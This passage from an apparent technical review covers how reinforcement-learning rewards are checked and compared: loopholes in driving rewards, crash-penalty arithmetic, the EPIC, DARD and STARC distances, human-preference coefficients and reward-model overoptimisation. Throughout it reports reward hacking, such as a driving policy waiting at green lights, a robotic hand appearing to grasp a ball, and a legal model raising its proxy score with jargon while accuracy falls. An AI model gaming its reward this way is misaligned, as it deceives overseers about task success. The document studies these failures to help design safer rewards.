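Knox and colleagues suggest testing for a loophole by taking a trajectory with unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Designers usually need a trained policy to reveal the behaviour, although they can also work through suspected loopholes on paper.

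In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe a loophole that a designer could have caught this way. When they retrained Roach, an earlier driving system, in the CARLA simulator, the policy sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The car was rewarded for matching a target speed, which was zero at red lights. Suppose the car gets 1 per second at the target speed and 0.25 per second for standing still when it should be moving, and that the light is green for 10 seconds and red for 60. Waiting through both phases gets 2.5 + 60 = 62.5. A learner that drives on but holds the target speed poorly, averaging 0.8 per second, gets 56 over the same 70 seconds. A perfect driver would get 70, so the loophole mostly affects policies that are still learning. In many of the training runs, the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached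 them.

The four warnings are quicker to check. One is a missing outcome, such as comfort, which Abouelazm and colleagues found had no reward term in nine driving papers. Another is redundancy, which is easier to overlook. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the reward counts damage to the car twice. But deleting either term would leave out a harm, because the collision term also covers injuries to people and the repair term also covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty and removing only the share for repairs.

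For eight papers, the reward designers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen the reward, and all had used trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and situations used to tune it (discussed in a later section). Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, or when they learn something new from a policy's behaviour about which outcomes they want.

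Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully described its reward, discount, time step and ending conditions. These details change the task. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 per second if steps last 100 milliseconds, but 0.25 per second if they last 400 milliseconds.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

A crash return of -1,000,000 can keep the car parked, as the previous section showed, and a parked car learns nothing more about driving. Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but add that the learner would be correct to stay parked, since its current policy is not safe enough to drive.

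They reply that any leniency should be part of the training, not the task. Besides starting from a competent policy, designers can begin with a small crash penalty and raise it as the driving improves. If arriving earns 10, driving is worthwhile for a learner that crashes on half its trips as long as the penalty is below 10. That limit rises to 990 at one crash in 100 trips, and to almost 1,000,000 at one in 100,000. The low penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is again the one the true reward defines.

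Later work confirms this difficulty. Jaeger and colleagues write that a crash penalty must be small enough not to punish the car for starting to drive, and they set theirs at 1, compared with a reward of 100 for completing the route. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a reward with only a collision penalty led to speeds near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because without a reward for progress, standing still is the best policy whatever the size of the penalty. Another reward in the same comparison weighted collisions ten times as heavily as abrupt movements, and the car drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

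There is less evidence for the reply. Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they leave learning from a properly strict reward to future research. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) applies the same principle in a method called PIES, which reduces the shaping to zero by the end of training. *CORAL* (2026) also changes the weights of a driving reward between training stages, but its formula raises the arrival bonus at each stage without a matching increase in the crash penalty. Taken alone, that change makes the reward more tolerant of crashes as training goes on, the opposite of what Knox and colleagues proposed.

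### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

The survey covers papers up to 2020, but several recent rewards would fail the same checks. Under Jaeger and colleagues' reward, a car that completes the route without infractions earns 100, one that crashes halfway earns 49, and a parked car earns 0, so driving scores higher than parking at any crash rate. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car gains 25 for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, driving scores higher than parking unless at least five in eight trips end with the car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

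Other designers draw the crash penalty at random, so that training includes both careful and reckless drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026), a car receives 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. Even at the strictest setting, the penalty for a collision at 15 metres per second is 2.5, which ten waypoints offset. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) is somewhat stricter. Its highest penalty for the same collision is 4.5, and reaching a goal gives 1, so if each trip has one goal, the penalties cancel out the rewards when a car crashes on about 18% of trips.

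*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second chunks. A chunk with a crash scores -5 and loses all credit for progress, so within one chunk a crash is worse than standing still. Over a longer trip, good chunks before the crash can outweigh the -5.

Reward shaping also remains in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the centre of the lane, as several of the surveyed papers did. Jaeger and colleagues tried to reward only what the car should do, not how it should do it, but they kept a lane-centre term because without it the car ignored lanes and drove unnaturally. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would receive in full.

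Some designers no longer tune the weights in a reward sum by hand. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) puts the terms on a common scale and sets their weights by a fixed procedure. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks the objectives instead, with safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A strict ranking has no exchange rate between crashes and progress, so the designer has to check the order instead.

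A reward that fails these checks can still produce a good driver. Jaeger and colleagues' policy had about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as Roach, and its driving score on the same benchmark was 64 against Roach's 22. They defend the reward by arguing that its best possible policy, which completes every route without an infraction, is also the best under the benchmark's score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose randomised reward Sisask followed, trained a policy that averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation once they had set the weights to favour safety. As with the three car trips, a wrong penalty for a crash does little harm if the trained policy almost never crashes. The indifference point matters most when training falls short or when the car meets conditions in which it can't drive safely and should stop. Both results come from simulators, where a crash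 during training does no real damage.

### Checking by hand

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, which they consider hard to carry out. They argue that driving is too complex for anyone to verify by hand, in practice, whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

This is a strong objection to the loophole check, since designers can only test the behaviours they think of. It is much weaker against comparing a crash with a parked car, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and found faults in seven of the nine rewards. Much of the survey's work was reconstructing other people's rewards, often by writing to the authors. A team checking its own reward already has those details, and could script the three trips in its simulator and have the software add up the returns.

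Abouelazm and colleagues call for an automatic framework for checking rewards and suggest starting from programs that search for dangerous traffic situations. However, those programs test a trained policy, so when one finds a crash, the designers still have to work out whether the reward or the learning caused it.

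## How is the distance between a reward and the intended goal measured?

The hand checks can prove that a reward is flawed, but a team choosing between two imperfect rewards also needs to know how far each one is from the goal. Simply subtracting a reward from the true reward fails to measure this distance, even in the many benchmarks where the true reward is available. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) explains why.

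A useful distance between rewards has to ignore both scale and potential-based shaping, because neither changes how a reward ranks policies. Multiplying the three car returns of 10, 0 and -50 by 100 changes the crash's return to -5,000, which is 4,950 away from the original, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Dividing the original returns by 1,000 gives 0.01, 0 and -0.05. These differ from their negatives by at most 0.1, although one reward favours arriving and the other favours crashing. Shaping causes similar trouble because it can change the reward for every step.

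### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. To remove shaping, it replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) - R(s, A, S′) - γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all picked independently at random. A potential Φ(s) lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s, so subtracting that average cancels it. The term with s′ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term cancels any constant.

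EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale. The result is the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 - ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a hospital robot is either at the depot or at the ward, and at each step it stays or moves to the other. The true reward is 4 for each delivery, which is a trip from the depot to the ward. A flawed proxy gives 4 for any step that ends at the ward, including waiting there. The table also shows a shaped version of the true reward, with a potential of 4 at the ward. The discount factor is 0.5 to keep the numbers simple.

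| Move | True reward | Shaped version | Flawed proxy | True or shaped, converted | Proxy, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1.5 | -2 |
| Depot to ward | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ward to depot | 0 | -4 | 0 | 0.5 | -2 |
| Stay at ward | 0 | -2 | 4 | -0.5 | 2 |

Under the true reward, a move that starts at the depot earns 2 on average, one that starts at the ward earns 0, and the overall average is 1. The converted reward for a delivery is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 - 2 - 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The shaped version looks different but converts to the same four numbers, so its distance from the true reward is 0. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53. A robot trained on the proxy would make one delivery and then stay at the ward, earning a true return of 4. Going back and forth would earn 5.33, so the regret is 1.33.

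Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from training on the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 - γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward's values. K measures how badly the sample under-represents the moves that the two best policies make. If the sample contains some move a thousandth as often as a policy makes it, K is at least 1,000. The bound holds for any dynamics, meaning any rule for how actions lead to new states, as long as the sample covers the relevant moves. It is very loose, though. With the four moves of the robot sampled equally, it comes to more than 130, and no policy in the example can lose more than 5.33. What it does guarantee is that regret shrinks to nothing as the distance does.

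Skalse and colleagues find the bound uninformative for a different reason, its factor of ‖R‖. If the potential at the ward were 4,000 instead of 4, the shaped reward would contain values in the thousands and the bound would grow accordingly, but the robot's largest possible loss would not increase. They argue that a loss should be compared with the gap between the best and worst policies, and prove that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to that gap. They also show that EPIC can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically.

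### DARD

Because EPIC picks states independently, it needs rewards for moves that can't happen. A written formula usually gives a sensible number for such a move, but a reward model may not, because its training data included nothing like it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

Their distance, DARD, keeps both steps of EPIC but uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

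C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) - R(s, A, S′) - γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. In the two-place hospital every move is possible, so DARD also gives 0.53. With a third place between the depot and the ward, the EPIC and DARD distances could differ, because EPIC would include impossible direct jumps between the depot and the ward.

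DARD doesn't avoid impossible moves completely. Its last term pairs S′ with a state that follows s′, and the move from the first to the second may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct two rewards that agree on every possible move but still have a positive DARD distance. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, which they call STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each has three steps: convert the reward to a standard form, divide it by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. In symbols,

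d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁) / n(c(R₁)), c(R₂) / n(c(R₂)))

where c is the conversion, n measures size and m measures distance. One suitable conversion is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) - V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the state that actually follows when the robot takes action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. In the hospital example, V is 3 at the depot and 1 at the ward, so a delivery converts to 4 - 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, as under EPIC. With ordinary Euclidean length for both n and m, the proxy's distance is 1.05. This is twice the EPIC value, because the scale here runs from 0 to 2.

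STARC differs from EPIC when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot skids on half its attempts to cross a wet floor. One reward subtracts 2 for each skid, and another subtracts 1 for each attempt. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so STARC gives a distance of 0. EPIC does not use the skid rate, so it gives a distance above 0.

STARC distances have a geometric interpretation. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each move, with later moves discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that move. A reward therefore defines a direction, and the best policy lies as far as possible in that direction. STARC distances are equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between two such directions once the irrelevant parts of both rewards are removed. The wider the angle, the more true return a policy can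 lose by optimizing the wrong reward.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into two bounds. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) - J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant for the environment. This covers any two policies, including imperfect ones. There is also a smaller constant L such that some pair of policies always loses at least L × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

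These results are strong, but they give the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. When the worst policy leads to a catastrophe, that range is very large. If arriving is worth 10 and a crash -1,000,000, a loss of 0.1% of the range is about 1,000, equivalent to one extra crash in every 1,000 trips. A safety case would therefore need a far smaller distance than one might assume from the percentage.

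The two bounds require knowledge of the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because it is enough to sample transitions, and the sample can come from the environment where the system will be used. That is reasonable for a benchmark but less convincing for a robot or a car, since designers often know least about the conditions it will meet. If ice raises the skid rate from 50% to 90%, the reward that penalizes each skid gives an average penalty of 1.8 per attempt while the other still gives 1, so two rewards with a distance of 0 in the test are no longer equivalent.

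### Do the distances predict regret?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a ball has to get around a wall. Two reward models had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on them had true returns of about -5.5, close to the -5.2 from training on the true reward. Two other models had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of -27 and -31. The test covered only four models, but the gap between the two pairs was wide, and the pattern held when the researchers moved the wall.

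Wulfe and colleagues found cases where EPIC fails. They wrote a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible move and returned random noise on impossible moves. In a task with bouncing balls, EPIC gave this reward a distance of 0.64 from the true one and DARD gave it 0, and a policy trained on it did well. For a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed a model that led to a return of 33 slightly closer to the true reward than one that led to 82. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the first and 0.050 for the second, but that difference is small when one return is less than half the other. They report that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as happens in robotics with short time steps.

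Skalse and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. The way size and distance were measured mattered at least as much, since using the largest single value instead of Euclidean length cut the correlation for EPIC's conversion to 0.052. The experiment measured regret only for the best policy for each reward, and random environments may not resemble a road or a hospital.

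In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off. On the robot arm, Skalse and colleagues measured a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct distance is 0. They think noise adds up because the calculation sums absolute values, and they note that the five rewards still came out in the expected order. But the order can also be wrong. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) estimated STARC distances for a simulated running robot. They got 0.67 for a shaped copy of the true reward, but only 0.25 for a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal. Setting a pass mark on an estimated STARC distance would be unwise for now.

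### Human rankings in place of a true reward

All three distances need a true reward, which real projects seldom have. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to work without one. The first is to compare candidates with an expensive, carefully checked stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a candidate within 0.10 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound. The second is to train several reward models by different methods and look for clusters, on the theory that models that agree are more likely to be right. However, models trained on data with the same gap may agree because they share the same error.

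The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, by Muslimani and colleagues, replaces the true reward with a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of trajectories, or gambles between trajectories, and the reward ranks the same pairs by return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

σ = (P - Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from -1 to 1.

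For the three car trips and the policy that crashes in a tenth of its trips, P is 5 and Q is 1, so σ = 4/6 = 0.67. If the policy crashed on one trip in six, it would score the same as parking under the reward, making that pair a tie, and σ would be 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. Rescaling the reward doesn't change σ, and neither does shaping, provided that the two options in each pair begin in the same state or the same mix of states.

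Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in a four-by-four grid. Their choice was the one that trained the better policy in 65% of cases when they saw only the reward functions, and in 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The researchers reported this as a 41% improvement. Participants also reported less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

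The study's participants believed that an expert had ranked the trajectories, but the ranking came from the same score that the researchers used to judge the trained policies. The study therefore shows that people choose better when they see a summary of the right answer, but not how well the coefficient works with noisy or mistaken preferences.

A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from a simulated moon landing, and 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward. The six who saw the coefficient produced rewards that led to a 63% landing rate on average, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The simulator's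 built-in reward led to successful landings every time.

The follow-up also trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. A pair that the model gets badly wrong then has almost no influence on training. That helps when the label is a mistake, but a correct label on a rare crash could lose its influence in the same way. A reward trained like this also needs fresh comparisons for its evaluation, since it was trained to score well on the old ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) avoids this by using the coefficient to compare learned rewards with the reward built into each simulator. On a humanoid standing task, its new method scored 0.63 and the next best scored 0.35.

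### How much agreement is enough?

The coefficient needs a fair amount of data. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used it in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* to discard unpromising rewards for a racing game before training. They later found that it needed about 100 comparisons to do comfortably better than chance at predicting which trained policy would be preferred. Their own runs had collected at most 40, so the filter had probably contributed little.

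People who knew the game agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.785 - 0.215 = 0.57. A reward that scores 0.6 against one person's choices therefore matches them about as well as another person would. A score well below 1 may be due to disagreement between people as much as to flaws in the reward.

The definition also assumes transitive preferences. If someone's preferences among three options form a cycle, the best possible coefficient is (2 - 1) / 3 = 0.33. One person may rarely have such preferences, but a majority vote among passengers, cyclists and residents can produce them even when each individual's preferences are transitive. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work.

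A more worrying problem for safety is that the coefficient counts every pair equally, whatever the stakes. If a reward gets 99 of 100 comparisons right but prefers a policy that crashes on every tenth trip to parking, the coefficient is 0.98. The score would be the same if the one mistake were between two equally harmless routes.

### Policies ranked automatically

Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons of pairs are too coarse to separate a good reward from a fairly good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient builds a longer ranking from the same kind of data. It assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward, and the rejected ones from a weaker policy. The procedure has four steps:

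1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how much each action is worth to the expert. Call this Q(s, a).
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve that policy repeatedly by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(Q(s, a)/α) and rescaling, where α sets the size of the step. This produces a series of policies from worst to best.
4. Run the policies in the environment, rank them by their return under the candidate reward, and compare this ranking with the order in which the procedure produced them.

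The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over the starting states. For K policies without ties it is

1 - 6 × Σd² / (K(K² - 1))

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. If the candidate reward swaps the best two of five policies, the result is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested five rewards in a grid puzzle and on the simulated running robot. In the puzzle, the new method scored the true reward and its shaped copy at 0.98, a reward with a small bonus for a second goal at 0.64, one with a large bonus at 0.48, and a constant reward at -0.94. The order was the same for the robot. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was 1 for the first four rewards. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the data contained only pairs of a good trajectory and a mediocre one, while the new method could also generate intermediate policies and run them.

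Running those policies is dangerous when failure can injure someone. Nobody would allow the weaker ones on a road, so the method needs a reliable simulator or an estimate from recorded data (off-policy evaluation, covered in a later section).

The assumption that the expert is optimal is also doubtful, because the better of two drives may still be too fast. If the preferred drivers all speed, the automatic ranking puts the policies that speed most like them at the top, and a reward that correctly penalises speeding gets a low score.

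Even with a perfect expert, the ranking can be wrong, because Q(s, a) is the value of an action if the expert takes over afterwards, and a beginner may not be able to use the opportunity. An update can therefore lower the policy's true value, although Wang and colleagues state that every update raises it in every state. Suppose a robot can take a lift, worth 5, or a ramp, worth 10 if handled correctly and 0 otherwise. The expert always handles the ramp correctly, but a beginner does so once in 100 attempts, so for the beginner it is worth 0.1. A beginner who chooses each route half the time averages 2.55. One update with α = 10 raises the use of the ramp to 62% but the success rate on it only to about 2.7%, so the average falls to 2.05. The method would count this update as an improvement and lower the true reward's score for ranking the updated policy below the original. The true reward's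 score of 0.98 suggests that this rarely happened in the two test tasks, but it is more likely where the best route is dangerous for an unskilled policy.

### Accidents that the sample leaves out

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to defeat EPIC, their own distance. It matched the true reward in the maze everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. A policy trained on it had a true return of -30. With transitions from random movement, its EPIC distance was only 0.017, smaller than that of any learned model in the experiment. With transitions from an expert, who never goes near the spot, it was 0.00005. The problem showed up only with transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the route. The distance was then 0.40.

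Human comparisons can also miss rare accidents. If a car crashes on one trip in 1,000, a random sample of 12 trips has a 98.8% chance of including no crash. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid task, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but the task included nothing like a rare accident.

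People usually compare single clips, and on those a crash return of -50 and one of -1,000,000 both get a perfect coefficient, so adding a crash to the sample isn't enough to test the size of the penalty. The definition also allows gambles, which designers can use to test it without causing any accidents. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked than let it crash once in 1,000 trips, but would accept one crash in a million. The reward with -50 ranks driving above parking in both cases, which is wrong at one crash in 1,000, while the reward with -1,000,000 matches the person's preference in both.

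## Why is testing a reward model unlike testing a supervised model?

Engineers train a reward model much as they train any supervised model, which learns to predict labels from labelled examples. They fit it to most of a set of comparisons labelled with people's preferences and measure its error on the rest. For a model that reads X-rays, a low error on held-out images is good evidence that it will do well on new ones, provided they come from similar patients and machines. A reward model with an equally low error can still produce a bad policy, because training the policy changes which inputs the reward model has to score.

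### How optimisation finds the errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question. It gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. If a tester draws pairs of different answers from the language model, only about 7.5% of the pairs include C. The reward model orders those pairs incorrectly and all the others correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 92%.

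Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling, which means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The chance that C is among the n answers, and is therefore kept, is 1 - 0.98ⁿ.

| Answers sampled | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because A replaces B, then falls because C turns up more often. With 19 samples the gain is gone. The reward model hasn't changed, and a test on ordinary pairs would still give 92%. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, except that it changes the policy until C becomes the usual answer.

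A supervised test measures average error, so a large error on a rare input hardly counts and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Optimising against a reward model instead selects the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and each score is off by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average error is close to zero, but the answer with the highest score is overrated by about 2.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

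In tasks with many steps, actions also determine later inputs. An error on one X-ray doesn't affect which X-ray comes next, but a robot can go to a place that the reward model overrates and stay there. If the model overrates one corridor by 0.5 per step, and the corridor makes up one in 10,000 test steps, the error adds only 0.00005 to the average test error. But a robot that stays there for 1,000 steps receives 500 points too many.

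The test labels for a reward model record what people chose, and people can be fooled, so the labels can differ from the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted those human choices perfectly would have had zero test error and still rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

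### When does a low error guarantee a good policy?

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) worked out when a low error in the reward model is enough for low regret. In a summary of their paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where the reward model is accurate on its training distribution but the best policy under it has high regret.

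Their definition of safe data starts from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each state-action pair in the training data. It also requires choosing a tolerated error ε for the reward model and a regret limit L for the policy. The error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe if every policy that is optimal under any reward model with an error of at most ε has a regret below L.

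The first result is encouraging. If D gives every state-action pair some probability, however small, there is always an ε above zero that makes D safe. As the average error shrinks, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, and eventually any policy that is optimal under the learned reward has low regret. The question is how small ε has to be. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

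ε < (1 - γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D(s, a) × L

where J is the expected return of a policy, R is the true reward, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest pair. The range of J can't exceed the range of R divided by 1 - γ, so everything before min D(s, a) comes to at most 1/√2, or 0.71. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 10%, the permitted error is at most

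0.71 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.00000007

or about 7 in 100 million. The number is so small because the whole error might fall on the rarest pair. An average error of 7 in 100 million could then be an error of 7% of the reward's range on that pair, which is tolerable. An average error of one in a million could mean that the reward model mistakes the worst possible reward for the best. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a cleverer proof could not relax it much. A million pairs is also very few. With a billion, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a billion, and the permitted error is a thousand times smaller again.

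In practice, developers first fix the tolerated error ε. The data distribution D is unsafe if there is a policy with a regret of at least L whose state-action pairs have a combined probability below ε under D. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that gives harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose such answers make up 0.1% of the training data and the tolerated error is 1%. The learned reward in the proof matches the true reward except on these answers, which all get the highest possible reward. The average error is at most 0.1%, which is within the tolerance. But a chatbot that always answers this way gets the maximum reward on every prompt, so it is optimal under the learned reward.

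This condition applies more readily to chatbots than to cars because it takes into account every action of the bad policy. A car that drives normally for ten minutes before swerving into a cyclist shares nearly all its actions with ordinary driving. Those actions are common in the data, so the condition doesn't apply. The data may still be unsafe, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for data to be unsafe. Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy, but calculating them requires the true reward.

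No distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε policies that each have a regret of at least L and no two of them have a state-action pair in common. Suppose the tolerated error is 1% and a chatbot can give harmful answers in 200 distinct styles, such as different languages or ciphers. Their shares of the training data can't total more than 100%, so at least one style has a share of 0.5% or less, which is below the tolerated error. Adding examples of that style reduces the share of other data.

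Fluri and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that a disastrous reward model could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one, and deep learning often does better than the worst case. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use, which seems about right. But the results do mean that someone arguing that a system is safe can't claim the policy must be good because the reward model's test error was low.

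A better learning algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is some true reward that forces a regret of order √(Cε), with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. Here ε is the average squared error and C measures how poorly the data cover the policy. Ignoring constants, a squared error of one in a million and a C of 10,000 give a regret of 0.1. This is still a worst case, but over true rewards instead of reward models.

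### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual protection is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives, where π₀ is the reference. If β is the weight of the penalty and r the score, the best policy is

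π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If one answer scores Δ more than another, its odds relative to the other are therefore multiplied by e^(Δ/β). A harmful answer that the reference gives once in a million times must score about 14β above the rest to reach a probability of 50%. The penalty protects against rare answers whose reward is moderately too high, but not against those whose reward is far too high.

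Fluri and colleagues show that a sufficiently small error guarantees that the penalised policy beats the reference policy, unless the reference was already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed tolerance, the data are still unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference gives rarely enough. Large language models probably meet that condition, since they spread a tiny amount of probability over an enormous number of answers.

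How well the penalty works also depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and extreme ones are very rare (a light tail), relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. If extreme errors are more common (a heavy tail), a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while staying very close to the reference and being no more useful than it. Suppose the reference gives some answer once in a billion times, and the reward model overrates that answer by a million. A policy that gives it once in 100,000 times raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of less than 0.0001. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, but they note that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so their positive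 result may not apply.

A small divergence is no guarantee in practice either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model during training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from -0.35 to -0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4, and its answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

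Staying close to the reference policy also can't remove errors that are already there. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard answers a learned safety model rejects, then return the highest-scoring answer left. If 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe one about 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that staying near the filtered reference limits the share of unsafe answers. For example, if 1% of the filtered answers are unsafe and the policy makes the answers it gives at most twice as likely, on average, as the filtered reference does, at most 11% of its answers are unsafe, however many it samples. Without any optimisation, the figure would still be 1%.

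### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned proxy. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models, and they then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, as in the three-answer example. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

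best-of-n: R = d(a - b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a - b × log d)

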